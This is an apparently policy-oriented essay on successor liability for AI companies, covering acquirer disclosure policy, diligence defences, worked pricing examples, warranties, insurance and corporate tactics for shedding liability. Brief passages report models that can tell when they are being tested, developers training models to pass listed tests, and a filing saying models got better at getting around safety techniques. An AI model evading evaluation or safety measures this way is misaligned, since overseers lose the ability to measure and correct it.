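On March 10, 2026 the department issued a single policy for all corporate crime except some antitrust cases. Under it, prosecutors decline to charge a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and repairs the damage in time, if there are no aggravating circumstances. A company whose honest report falls short of the conditions can still get 50 to 75 per cent off the bottom of the fine range, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Reporting only to a regulator generally does not count. Reed Smith notes that the policy covers misconduct an acquirer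 finds before or after the deal. A footnote describes the acquirer policy as a subset of the new one, and Akin's *DOJ Speaks with One Voice* (2026) concludes that buyers should consider both, so the acquirer policy's six-month and one-year deadlines appear to survive. It is less clear whether individual divisions' special rules do, and Akin thinks the National Security Division's provisions on acquisitions have probably gone.

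A drafter could borrow the idea of a reporting period after closing, because the buyer doesn't have the weights, the logs and the staff until then. But six months is too long for a model still in use. The hospital patients died six months after the sale, so a buyer who used the whole period could have reported the fault on the day they died. The exception for imminent harm would have to become the normal rule, with a deadline of days.

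The department's policy also spares the acquirer punishment but still requires it to compensate victims and give up the profits of the crime. An AI statute that followed this closely would excuse a diligent buyer from penalties and punitive damages but not from compensation. That would protect the families but give the buyer little reason to inspect, because compensation is most of what it stands to lose.

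### How much protection an inspection should earn

Suppose again that courts would award the hospital victims $250 million, so that a large buyer facing a 2 per cent chance of disaster expects to pay $5 million. If a $50,000 checklist removed that liability, every buyer would pay for the checklist and then offer as much for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so the founders would lose nothing by skimping on tests. Chen found that pollution rose at some weak companies after the 2002 defence, which is consistent with this concern.

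If the defence required the buyer to prove the model safe, nobody could meet it. An inspection would still help set the price but would not protect the buyer from liability, and some buyers would switch to deals that the statute did not cover. A legislature that prefers to have no defence should say so openly instead of writing one that always fails. The land rules avoid this problem by requiring a procedure, not a result. The professional need only gather information that is available within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, and must judge how reliable it is.

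A partial defence would reduce a diligent buyer's liability without ending it. Suppose a buyer that inspects the model properly, reports what it finds, and repairs or withdraws the model owes no more than the $50 million it paid. Its expected liability would fall from $5 million to $1 million. The buyer would save money as long as the inspection and repairs cost less than $4 million, and it would still have a reason to deduct $1 million from the price.

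Victims would pay for this bargain, since after a disaster they could collect $50 million at most instead of $250 million. Without an inspection, their expected uncompensated loss is 2 per cent of $750 million, or $15 million. With one, it is *p* × $950 million, where *p* is the chance of disaster once the buyer has acted on what it found. Patients as a group are better off only if

*p* < 15 / 950, or about 1.6 per cent

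So the inspection must cut the risk by at least a fifth. That seems achievable for a product like the prescription checker, which has years of hospital records to examine, but nobody yet knows whether it is achievable for a general model that can tell when it is being tested. Buyers whose liability the statute already caps at the purchase price would need a different reward for inspecting, such as a cap at half the price.

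Three rules would make a weak checklist harder to exploit. The assessor's fee should not depend on whether the deal closes. Judges should be able to reject a report that looks complete but ignores obvious warnings, as the *BCW* judge did. The protection should also apply only to the version of the model that the assessor examined. Land changes little in 180 days, but a developer can retrain a model overnight, and test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. These rules need not slow every sale. The land rules let a buyer reuse an earlier inspection if somebody updates it, and a start-up could likewise keep a current assessment on file to show any bidder.

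The statute should not list the tests, because the list would soon be out of date and developers could train their models to pass it. Instead, an agency could approve new versions of a standard, as EPA does with ASTM's, if the legislature clearly gives it that power. In 2002, Congress could rely on an industry standard while EPA wrote its rule, but AI has no comparable standard. A legislature acting now could start by offering the defence for products whose real-world errors an assessor can count, such as prescription checkers, and leave buyers of general models fully liable until a tested standard exists.

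## Turning inherited risk into a price

After inspecting a model, a buyer still has to decide how much less to offer for the company. Successor liability makes founders more careful only if the discount reduces their own proceeds and is smaller for a safe model than for a dangerous one.

### A worked example

Suppose a start-up with $500 million in assets sells an AI agent that manages computer networks for several thousand companies. There is a 2 per cent chance that the copies it has already released will cause $1 billion of harm, and a 0.2 per cent chance that they will cause $20 billion. Either disaster would bankrupt the start-up, so if it stays independent it expects to pay

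(0.02 × $500 million) + (0.002 × $500 million) = $11 million

A buyer with $50 billion could pay for either disaster in full. If it inherits the liability, it expects to pay

(0.02 × $1 billion) + (0.002 × $20 billion) = $60 million

The $20 billion disaster accounts for only $1 million of the start-up's bill but $40 million of the buyer's.

Now suppose the founders could halve both chances by spending $15 million on a safety fix. The fix is worth making because it would prevent $30 million of expected harm. But it would save the independent start-up only $5.5 million, so founders who never expect to sell will not pay for it. It would save a buyer the full $30 million, so if several rich buyers compete for the start-up and can see that the fix works, they will pay $30 million more for the company.

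Founders have to decide before they know whether they will sell. If *s* is the chance of a sale to such a buyer, the fix pays when

(*s* × $30 million) + ((1 − *s*) × $5.5 million) > $15 million

which requires *s* to be above about 39 per cent. Under present law the prospect of a sale works the other way. A buyer of the assets normally leaves the liability behind, so it pays nothing extra for the fix, and founders who expect such a sale and can keep the money have even less reason to make it.

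Buyers will not always recognise a good fix. If they recognise it with probability *r*, a sale is worth *r* × $30 million to founders who made it, and they need a higher chance of a sale:

| Chance that the buyer recognises the fix | Chance of a sale that founders need |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 76 per cent |
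| 50 per cent | Even a certain sale only returns the $15 million |

If buyers recognise the fix only half the time, then, it never pays.

These figures assume that everyone is risk-neutral (caring only about average outcomes), nobody has insurance, victims recover in full, and founders bear the whole price cut. The last assumption holds if rich buyers compete. With a single bidder, the two sides might split the gain from the sale equally. The fix would then raise the price by $17.75 million, and the founders would need a 78 per cent chance of a sale.

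The example also leaves out the chance that the start-up fails. A company that has run out of money has nothing left to lose from a disaster, so the fix saves its owners nothing. If the start-up has an even chance of failing, the fix cannot pay for itself even if every other outcome is a sale, and few start-ups can count on better odds.

But founders can wait until a rich bidder appears. The chance of a sale may then be close to 100 per cent, and the fix is profitable as long as the buyer is more likely than not to recognise it. So a successor rule may produce a burst of safety work shortly before a sale. That work would still protect people who use the released copies afterwards, but it would not help anyone the model harmed while the founders were waiting.

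The buyer's size also matters. A buyer with $5 billion expects to pay $30 million in liability, and the fix saves it only $15 million, which is what the fix costs. If the buyer is any smaller, the fix is never worth its cost. Capping a buyer's liability at a purchase price of $500 million has a similar effect, because it lowers the expected payment back to $11 million. A cap that protects only buyers who repair what they find works better. Such a buyer would deduct the $15 million repair cost from its offer, so the founders would pay for the fix either way, though perhaps later than they should.

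A legislature could raise damages to make up for buyers' failure to recognise the fix. If buyers recognise it half the time, doubling the damages they owe brings the required chance of a sale back to 39 per cent. But the buyer would then expect to pay $120 million, and many useful sales would no longer be worth making. Better ways of checking models would achieve the same result without discouraging those sales, so a drafter should probably spend more effort on them than on the size of the damages.

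### What contracts can move back to the seller

Besides cutting the price, the buyer can allocate the risk by asking for an indemnity. The advantage of an indemnity is that the buyer doesn't need to know whether the founders have made the fix, because founders who know they have made it expect to pay half as much under the indemnity as founders who have not.

But an indemnity is worth only what the seller can pay. If the founders promise to return up to $500 million, the promise is worth 2.2 per cent of that to the buyer, or $11 million. That equals what the start-up expected to pay on its own, because the founders have no more money to lose after the sale than the company had before it. The other $49 million has to come off the price.

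Escrow makes the promise more reliable but covers much less. Seyfarth Shaw's *Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2025) examined more than 150 acquisitions of private companies for under $1 billion, signed in 2024 and early 2025. Where the buyer had no insurance against false statements by the seller, the median escrow was about 9 per cent of the price, or $45 million in the example, and it usually lasted 12 months. Even assuming that any disaster would happen within that year, the escrow would be worth only about $1 million to the buyer.

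Reed Smith recommends separate 18-to-24-month escrows for AI risks and an indemnity that expressly covers AI harm resulting from the seller's conduct before closing. It also suggests reducing the price if tests before closing reveal a serious problem. The price reduction is the contract term closest to the successor-liability argument, because the founders lose money when the buyer finds the fault.

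Some buyers use an earn-out, which holds back part of the payment until the business meets agreed targets. Katten, a law firm, describes earn-outs tied to technical milestones as common in AI deals. A buyer could use one for safety by paying the founders an extra sum if the model causes no serious incident for two years. This would give the founders a reason to fix faults that the buyer cannot see, but also a reason to conceal incidents.

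A warranty is a statement of fact about the business that the seller makes in the contract, and the buyer can claim compensation if it is false. Torys' *Acquiring AI* (2025) lists topics that buyers may want warranties to cover, including whether the target's AI has injured anyone and whether anyone has complained or threatened to sue. Sellers try to keep these warranties narrow. Katten advises replacing a broad warranty that a system is accurate or reliable with one that names the datasets, benchmarks and error rates. A seller can satisfy the narrower warranty even if the model passes its tests and later causes a disaster.

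A warranty therefore works mainly by forcing disclosure. Founders who admit they skipped the $15 million fix do not breach the warranty, but the buyer then knows to offer less. Katten notes that a target may retrain its models or alter their safety guardrails between signing and regulatory approval, so the contract should also give the buyer the right to refuse such changes.

### Warranty insurance

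Buyers often insure themselves against false warranties. Seyfarth Shaw found such policies in 53 per cent of the deals it surveyed, down from 57 per cent a year earlier. The American Bar Association's study of private deals, which used a different sample, found that the share referring to this insurance had risen from 55 to 63 per cent, according to K&L Gates.

This insurance greatly reduces what the seller has at stake after closing. The median escrow in Seyfarth Shaw's insured deals was 0.3 per cent of the price, which would be $1.5 million in the example. Fasken (2026) cites a study by SRS Acquiom, a firm that administers payments after deals, in which the median indemnity escrow in 2025 was 10 per cent of deal value without insurance and 0.5 per cent with it. Founders who sell to an insured buyer usually have little to lose if the model later causes harm, so a higher sale price is almost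 the only reward they can get for having made it safe.

Insurers can partly replace the seller's incentive by inspecting the target themselves. Mondaq reports that warranty insurers have started to investigate targets' use of AI, and that some policies now exclude AI risks. MoFo's *M&A Annual Review 2025* found some warranty insurers beginning to consider such exclusions. Katten says insurers may ask about training data, open-source code, privacy and model performance. Of these, only model performance has much to do with whether the model might injure someone.

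Warranty insurance also gives buyers a reason not to inspect closely. Reed Smith tells buyers to expect policies to exclude problems they already know about, so a buyer who finds a dangerous fault before closing loses cover that it might have kept by not testing. A successor statute that rewards inspection would counter this incentive.

### How common AI warranties are

The law firm Torys called AI warranties increasingly common in March 2025. *Acquisition Agreements* (2025), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, quotes a white paper from the law firm Wachtell that also describes a trend towards them, although ordinary intellectual property warranties already cover many of the same issues.

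The counts are less impressive. Bloomberg Law's *Where AI Deal Terms Are Emerging in M&A Agreements* (2024) found 73 clauses mentioning artificial intelligence in public merger agreements by late July 2024, compared with a total in the mid-50s in each of the previous three years. These clauses are not necessarily warranties, and publicly filed agreements mostly involve larger companies than the typical AI start-up. Lawyers who draft ordinary technology contracts have been slower to address AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) examined more than 670 service and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that they rarely dealt with AI specifically.

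Seyfarth Shaw's survey tracks warranties on taxes, intellectual property, the environment and other subjects, but has no category for AI. None of these figures shows what share of acquisitions include an AI warranty, or how many include one about injury to people.

Sellers may be becoming less willing to give warranties about cybersecurity, a related subject. Fasken reports that 22 per cent of deals in the latest SRS Acquiom study had no cybersecurity warranty, up from 5 per cent the year before, and offers the rapid development of AI as one possible explanation. The mix of deals could also have changed. But if sellers no longer feel able to vouch for their computer security, they are unlikely to want to promise that a model will behave well in settings where they have never tested it.

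### Insurers' new exclusions and new policies

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so after a loss the insurer and the customer would argue over whether the policy covered it. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) describes insurers adding broad AI exclusions when customers renew their cyber, general liability, and errors and omissions (professional mistakes) policies.

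The insurer Berkley wrote one of the broadest exclusions. According to Policyholder Pulse, it excludes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, and it applies to policies covering professional mistakes, directors and officers, and the managers of employee benefit plans. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also reduce cover in ways that are easier to miss, by revising their standard forms and narrowing definitions.

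The reach of these exclusions is still uncertain. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), an interviewee, McMullin, expected insurers to apply them most aggressively to professional and directors' liability policies, and lawsuits to follow once insurers deny claims.

The exclusions make the example's assumption of no insurance more realistic. Under a successor rule, a buyer without insurance bears the inherited risk itself, so it has more reason to inspect the start-up and offer less. But a start-up without insurance has less money to compensate its victims, and a small buyer may decide that it cannot take the risk at all.

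A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three. Munich Re's aiSure backs promises about how well a system performs. Armilla, which launched its cover in 2025 with backing from the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, requires ongoing assessments of the model's quality. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 to medium and large companies that use generative AI.

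Armilla's requirement could help with the recognition problem. An insurer that assesses a model and then risks its own money on the result is more credible than the seller, so founders could show bidders the policy and its premium. In the example, raising the buyer's chance of recognising the fix from 50 to 75 per cent would make an otherwise hopeless investment worthwhile when a sale is somewhat more likely than not.

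Insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer's monitoring reduces risk-taking more than being covered encourages it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the potential benefit is greatest for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers do not punish a company for those as they do for a faulty product. Trout does not expect insurers to achieve that benefit by themselves, and favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers it covers, and a legal requirement to bring it about. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this conclusion but did not fund the research.

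### Three buyers of known and unknown harm

Among older deals, Verizon's purchase of Yahoo is the clearest example of an acquirer charging a seller for inherited liability. In July 2016 Verizon agreed to pay $4.83 billion for Yahoo's internet business. Yahoo then disclosed that hackers had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts in 2014 and from more than a billion in 2013. In February 2017 the companies cut the price by $350 million, or about 7 per cent.

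Verizon and the part of Yahoo that it was not buying also agreed to split equally the future costs of customers' lawsuits and most government investigations. The seller kept all the costs of shareholder lawsuits and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation. Customers eventually settled for $117.5 million, half of which is less than $60 million, so most of the price cut must have been for something else, probably the risk that users would leave.

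Verizon could bargain because the thefts came to light before the deal closed. In October 2017, four months after closing, Verizon learned that the 2013 theft had affected all three billion Yahoo accounts, but by then it was too late to change the price.

Marriott was less lucky when it bought the hotel group Starwood in September 2016 for about $13 billion. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since 2014, but Marriott did not find them until September 2018. There had been a hint in November 2015, when Starwood disclosed, days after the companies announced the deal, that malicious software had infected payment systems at some of its hotels. The following spring, Marriott raised its offer to beat a rival bidder.

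In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator said that Marriott had not investigated Starwood thoroughly enough before buying it, and proposed a fine of £99 million. It eventually imposed a fine of £18.4 million for the period after new European privacy rules took effect in May 2018. In 2024 Marriott also agreed to pay American states $52 million. Together, the two penalties were about 0.6 per cent of the purchase price. Even a buyer who had foreseen them exactly would have asked for a discount too small for anyone outside the deal to notice.

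The German company Bayer inherited a far larger bill from Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup. Bayer agreed to buy Monsanto in September 2016 for $66 billion including debt. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified Roundup's main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in March 2015, and people with cancer had begun to sue before the deal. In August 2018, two months after Bayer completed the purchase, a California jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which the courts later reduced. Bayer's shares lost about a tenth of their value on the next trading day. In 2020 Bayer agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle most of the claims, roughly a sixth of what it had paid for the company.

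Bayer may have overlooked the danger, or judged it unlikely and been unlucky. If it had put the chance of a $10 billion bill at 5 per cent, the right discount would have been $500 million, which would be impossible to spot in a $66 billion price. Its shareholders seem to have been surprised, since the shares would not have fallen so far if the market had expected the verdict.

Monsanto also became a subsidiary, so the Roundup claims remained legally against Monsanto. Bayer still paid to settle them because Monsanto was worth much more than the claims, and Bayer could have lost the business it had just bought if it had refused. Separate incorporation protects a parent mainly when the subsidiary is worth less than it owes.

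These three deals are famous because the harm came out. Buyers who found a problem early and quietly offered less do not make the news, so the cases probably understate how often acquirers price such risks. They do suggest that pricing depends on the buyer knowing about a specific harm, as Verizon did when it learned, before paying, of thefts from Yahoo that had already happened. The worked example involves only a small chance of future harm, which is harder to bargain over.

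### SpaceX, xAI and the claims over Grok

The largest AI acquisition to date is weak evidence of how acquirers price inherited risk. In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, and no investment bank gave an opinion on whether the price was fair, according to TaxProf Blog (2026). Elon Musk controlled both companies, so there was no opposing negotiator to demand a discount for Grok's legal troubles.

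Those troubles were already public. In January, X, the social network that xAI owned, had said it was taking steps to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. SpaceX kept xAI as a subsidiary. Gary Simon, a merger lawyer at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, said in The Star's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) that under this structure the parent need not take on the target's earlier liabilities, and called this protection a key reason for using it. A successor rule that did not cover share purchases would not affect this arrangement.

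SpaceX then had to describe the risk to investors because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its May 2026 filing disclosed allegations that people had used its AI products to create explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. It warned of lawsuits, government action and the loss of access to some markets. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that it was unclear whether regulators could shut out the whole company or only xAI. SpaceX's investors therefore had a reason to care about xAI's safety risks, even if the corporate structure was supposed to protect the rest of the company.

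The filing also disclosed that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, some of which might come from the Grok complaints, according to a news report carried by traeai. The company's first quarterly report, in August 2026, gave a figure of $354 million (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). The difference could reflect payments or new estimates, and neither total shows how much relates to Grok. The August figure is about 0.14 per cent of the value the deal put on xAI.

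Reserves like these would miss most of the risk a successor rule is meant to price. A company sets money aside only for losses that are probable and that it can reasonably estimate. A 2 per cent chance of a $1 billion disaster is not probable, so the buyer in the worked example would record nothing, even though that risk alone should have lowered the price it paid for the target by $20 million.

At least one plaintiff has already tried to hold an acquirer liable. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in California, alleging that he lost his job for raising concerns about Grok's safety, as the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). He left in September 2025, before SpaceX bought xAI. The suit concerns employment, but an injured user would face the same question of whether SpaceX is liable for xAI's conduct before the purchase.

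### What Anthropic told its investors

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, the risk section of its filing ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The company warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which might reduce its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. For a buyer who has to judge whether a safety fix works, this means *r* may fall as models improve.

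Anthropic also told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company warned of liability after a severe incident, and of losing ground to competitors if it delays a release for more testing. The filing therefore describes both the cost of accidents and the cost of preventing them, but gives no figure for either.

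Long warnings do not necessarily mean that the company or its investors take the risks seriously. A company that discloses a risk is harder to sue later for hiding it, so lawyers tend to include everything. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also noted that the company had $131 billion on hand. That is more than twice what the buyer in the example has, so it is realistic to assume an acquirer rich enough to take a $20 billion claim seriously.

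Nobody can tell from the share price whether investors deducted anything for safety risk. An investor who sees a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless should pay about 1 per cent less for them, and ordinary price movements would hide a difference that small.

No AI acquisition is publicly known to have been repriced or abandoned because of what a buyer learned about a model's safety. Some cases may have gone unreported, since the terms of private deals are usually confidential and buyers who walk away seldom explain why. The closest example is Disney's low opening bid for the bankrupt Character Technologies. That bid is poor evidence of a discount for inherited liability, because a bankruptcy court can often let the buyer take the business without the old claims.

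## Stopping firms from leaving the liability in an empty company

Bankruptcy is only one way to separate a business from liability for the harm it has done. If another method costs less than the discount a buyer would demand for inherited claims, the seller will use it and the discount will disappear. Chemical, oil, shipping and car companies have tried most of these methods, usually by leaving the hazardous activity, or the liability for it, with a company that cannot pay.

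### Small firms for dangerous work

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the Kepone back to it. Fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic, and both companies were illegally discharging Kepone into the James River in Virginia. In 1975 EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32 (Alberini and Austin 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*). The next year a federal judge fined Allied $13.2 million for its own discharges, not those of Life Sciences.

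Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tried to find out how common such arrangements were. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, because the delay gives a company time to pass a dangerous task to a small firm that may close before anybody falls ill. Their regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy showed that, between 1967 and 1980, small firms multiplied faster in hazardous industries than elsewhere. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, a reprint of their study as a book chapter, links the increase to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

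Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out that the study did not separate small firms owned by larger companies from independent ones. The number of small firms can also grow when nobody is trying to avoid paying claims. If a firm's expected claims grow faster than its output, the firm size with the lowest average cost shrinks and more firms enter, even if all of them could pay their claims.

Alberini and Austin looked for the same pattern in spills of hazardous substances from 1987 to 1995, comparing states whose own Superfund laws imposed strict liability with states that required proof of negligence. Strict liability seemed to have no effect until they accounted for the greater likelihood that states with worse spills would adopt it. It then appeared to make spills less severe. They also found signs that companies were moving riskier processes to small firms, and thought the practice was widespread.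 The abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* is more cautious, saying that small firms may have specialised in riskier work but had not necessarily grown in number. This casts more doubt on Ringleb and Wiggins's evidence about new firms than on the idea that dangerous work moves to firms that cannot pay for the harm it causes.

Oil shipping shows why a firm might want to move its liability into another company. In 1990 Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) describes how Shell and Elf then announced that they would carry less oil to the United States in their own ships, and how refiners began refusing to own oil until it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own the oil in transit and bear the risk for at least 10 cents a barrel. At 10 cents, a refiner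 could shed the risk of a million-barrel cargo for $100,000. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 per cent of tankers in American trade in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991, though much of that rise may have come before the 1990 Act.

An AI company could give a subsidiary $5 million and a licence to release a risky model, while the parent kept the weights, the computers and the profits. It could also let an independent start-up sell the riskiest application, as Allied did with Kepone. Successor liability would not apply in either case, because nobody has bought a business. Subsidiaries are common in AI, and SpaceX kept xAI as one, but xAI had substantial assets. There is no public record of a developer releasing a model through a thinly funded affiliate to avoid liability. That motive would be hard to prove, since companies also set up subsidiaries for tax and regulatory reasons.

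Victims would find it even harder to recover damages if the firm used a foreign affiliate, because they would have to persuade an American court that it had jurisdiction over the affiliate and then collect from assets in another country. New York's law applies to any frontier model operating even partly in the state, but a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no property there. The European Union's new product liability directive also makes a foreign manufacturer's importer, or its representative in the EU, liable. An American statute could likewise make a domestic company liable for harm caused by a foreign model it hosts or resells, but this would not help if people downloaded the weights directly from abroad.

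### Spin-offs

In a spin-off, a company turns part of its business into a separate company and gives the shares to its own shareholders. DuPont did this in 2015 with Chemours, which took over the business that made Teflon. Chemours agreed to indemnify DuPont, without limit, for claims over PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. It also borrowed to pay DuPont a dividend of about $3.9 billion.

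DuPont had estimated its maximum realistic liability in the Ohio PFOA cases at $128 million. They settled in 2017 for $671 million, with DuPont and Chemours each paying half. Chemours sued DuPont in 2019, arguing that DuPont had imposed the terms of the spin-off and badly understated the liabilities. Delaware's courts sent the dispute to private arbitration without deciding who was right. In 2021 Chemours agreed to pay half of up to $4 billion in future costs, with the other half paid by DuPont and Corteva, another company that had come out of DuPont. DuPont therefore kept part of the liability it had tried to leave entirely with Chemours, but only because Chemours had enough money to fight.

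In 2002 Kerr-McGee, an oil company with a decades-long history of chemical pollution, moved its valuable oil and gas business into a new company, leaving the chemical business and the old pollution claims behind. The remainder became Tronox, which Kerr-McGee sold or gave to shareholders in 2005 and 2006. A few months later Anadarko, a larger oil company, bought Kerr-McGee for about $16 billion. Tronox went bankrupt in January 2009.

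Tronox and the federal government sued to recover what Kerr-McGee had taken out. Kerr-McGee replied that the 2002 transfer was too old to challenge, but the bankruptcy judge treated all the steps as one scheme. He ruled in December 2013 that Kerr-McGee had meant to hinder its creditors and had left Tronox insolvent. The case settled in 2014 for $5.15 billion, including about $4.4 billion for cleaning up pollution. Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, paid the settlement. It was nearly a third of the purchase price, so an acquirer has reason to check whether its target has recently got rid of a troubled business.

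A developer facing hundreds of suits over a chatbot for teenagers could spin off the chatbot and keep its models and its coding business. No AI company appears to have done so. An ordinary successor rule would make the spun-off company liable, which is what the parent wants. To prevent this, the statute would have to say that when a company divides, every part that received assets stays liable for harm done before the split.

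### Sales to owners under less pressure

A company can also sell its dangerous business to a buyer outside its corporate group. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied sales of polluting factories by American companies under environmental pressure. The buyers faced less of this pressure and were often the sellers' suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners. Pollution did not fall after the sales, but the sellers promoted their environmental policies in calls with investors, received better ratings and spent less on compliance. Duchin and colleagues add in a research brief that most of these patterns did not appear when companies sold clean factories, which suggests that environmental pressure caused them.

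The study shows that a seller can gain from a sale that does nothing for the people living near the plant. It does not show that the new owners were more careless, since pollution did not rise either. The buyer's lack of money matters more when the cleanup is due. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* describes Remnant, which took over old oil wells in 2015 and was bankrupt within four years. Its managers moved assets and liabilities between companies they ran. Remnant left 401 wells in New Mexico, many of them idle.

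In the hospital example, if the large technology company sold the prescription business to a buyer with only $50 million in assets, the expected bill would fall from $20 million to $1 million. Together, the two companies would gain the $19 million difference, and patients would lose the same amount in expected compensation.

The seller would remain liable for copies it had supplied itself. But if it had run the business through a subsidiary, it could sell the subsidiary's shares and owe nothing unless a court pierced the corporate veil. A developer could pass a companion chatbot to a little-known firm this way and keep earning licence fees from it. A successor rule should therefore make the buyer liable without ever releasing the seller. For copies supplied after the sale, the rule could keep the seller liable as long as it still supplies the model or shares in the revenue.

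### Splitting a company in bankruptcy

By 2021 Johnson & Johnson faced about 38,000 claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer, which it denies. Texas law lets a company split in two and choose which resulting company gets each asset and debt. Johnson & Johnson's consumer subsidiary used this law that October to put the talc claims into a new company, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. The filing put the lawsuits on hold, although Johnson & Johnson itself was never bankrupt.

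LTL was not an empty company, because Johnson & Johnson and its consumer business had promised it funding worth at least $61.5 billion. In January 2023 the Third Circuit ordered its bankruptcy case dismissed because a company with that promise was not in financial distress. LTL gave up part of the funding and filed again within hours of the formal dismissal in April, and a judge dismissed the second case in July for the same reason. Johnson & Johnson tried a third time in Texas in 2024, through a new company called Red River Talc and with a settlement plan worth about $8 billion. A judge rejected the plan in March 2025 because he found flaws in how lawyers had collected claimants' votes and because it shielded too many other companies from suit.

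LTL lost because it had too much money to count as financially distressed, so a company that gave its offshoot less money might pass that test. The parent company would then risk a suit like the one against Kerr-McGee, but Texas law makes such suits harder by treating a division as involving no transfer of assets. Judges in North Carolina have been more accommodating, refusing to dismiss the bankruptcy of Bestwall, which Georgia-Pacific created through the same kind of division in 2017 to hold its asbestos claims.

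Any AI company organised in Texas, or willing to become a Texas company for a day, could do the same with claims over its chatbot. None has, and they have little reason to yet, because the California proceeding against OpenAI had only 33 suits in December 2026.

### Free-and-clear sales

In a free-and-clear sale, a bankruptcy court lets a buyer take assets without the claims attached to them. General Motors went bankrupt in June 2009 and within six weeks sold its main business to a new, government-financed company. The new GM accepted liability for accidents after the sale in cars the old company had made, but not for earlier accidents or for most claims that the cars were worth less than their owners had paid.

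In 2014 the new GM recalled 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths. When victims sued, the company argued that the sale order protected it from their claims. In 2016 the Second Circuit ruled that the order did not bar claims by people who owned the cars at the time of the sale, because the old GM knew or should have known about the switch and had not told them, so they had no chance to object at the sale hearing. The court also held that the order did not cover claims by people who bought used cars after the sale, since they had no dealings with the old company before its bankruptcy.

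One AI company, Character Technologies, is already being auctioned in a Delaware bankruptcy court. If nobody beats Disney's opening bid, the price will not cover the company's debts, and injured users will share whatever is left after secured lenders are paid. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, held in 2003 that American Airlines could buy the failed Trans World Airlines free of its workers' discrimination claims.

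The reasoning in the GM case would help some victims of AI. The hospital patients were hurt after the start-up sold its business, so a court might well let them sue the buyer even if the sale had gone through bankruptcy. They would still need a rule that made the buyer liable. People the model had already injured would be worse off, because a federal sale order overrides a state successor statute, and only Congress can change that. A state could try to obtain an order requiring the buyer to repair or withdraw the model, which might survive bankruptcy as Apex Oil's cleanup duty did.

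### Making the whole group pay

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, addressed thinly funded affiliates most directly. It would have made affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure stood in the way of recovery. The clause had been in the bill since at least June 2024, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised an earlier version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but New York's first RAISE bill later copied the clause almost word for word.

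Before Governor Hochul made her changes to the RAISE Act, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called a complete rewrite, New York's legislators had already dropped the clause that let regulators pierce the corporate veil. Older legal guides can therefore mislead drafters. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, for example, describes the clause as part of the Act. The text that takes effect in January 2027 counts affiliates only toward revenue. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm, so a parent could blame its own subsidiary.

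Copying the old clause would not be enough. It applied only to suits by the state's attorney general, who could seek damages in California but only penalties and court orders in New York, so the hospital families could not have used it in their own negligence suit. The word "purposely" would also have led to years of argument about motive, as in the Kerr-McGee case, and a parent with a plausible tax reason might have won. The clause also covered only affiliates, which would have excluded an independent contractor like Life Sciences or a spun-off company like Chemours.

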